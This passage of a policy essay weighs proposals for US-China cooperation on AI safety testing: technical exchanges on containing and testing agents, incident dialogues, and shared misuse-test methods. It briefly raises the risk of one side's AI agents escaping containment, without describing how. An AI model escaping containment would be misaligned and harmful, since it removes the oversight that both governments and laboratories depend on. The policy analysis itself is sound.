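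Sheehan's technical exchanges would go further, because laboratories would discuss how they contain and test agents. He argues that such exchanges could improve safety practices without immediately requiring binding restraints on both sides. The side with better methods would reveal more, but it would also be safer from the other side's escaped agents. The Carnegie proposal to discuss how to test for extreme risks is more open to the objection that offensive methods are valuable. Its supporters could answer much of that objection by discussing scoring, containment and old vulnerabilities before elicitation.

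Other proposals focus on keeping the two governments in contact. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren use the two countries' existing military talks on safety at sea as a model. They find that such talks last when meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow and both sides gain something. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposes finding a way to define urgent safety concerns and share AI research. Neither proposal would measure a model's hacking skill, but testers need somewhere to agree on definitions and on how many attempts a model gets. In ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, a former US diplomat recalls that past efforts turned into airings of grievances or were derailed by unrelated issues. A narrow exercise between technical institutes might be easier to protect from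 such disputes, but either government could still cancel it.

James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, rejects arms control as a framework for now. He cites different perceptions of risk and a lack of the data that such negotiations need, and would rather discuss standards, principles and guidelines. Comparable tests would supply some of that data, which is a reason to run them.

Two proposals in the Tsinghua report attach more consequences to testing. R Street's objection applies fully to Lu Chuanying's convention on open models, because a binding minimum standard is an enforceable limit. Xiao Qian's plan for misuse tests before release could avoid the objection if Chinese and American testers used a common method and each government decided for itself how to respond to a bad result. Developers in both countries could still release a dangerous model, but they would find it harder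 to argue that there was no agreed way to measure the danger.
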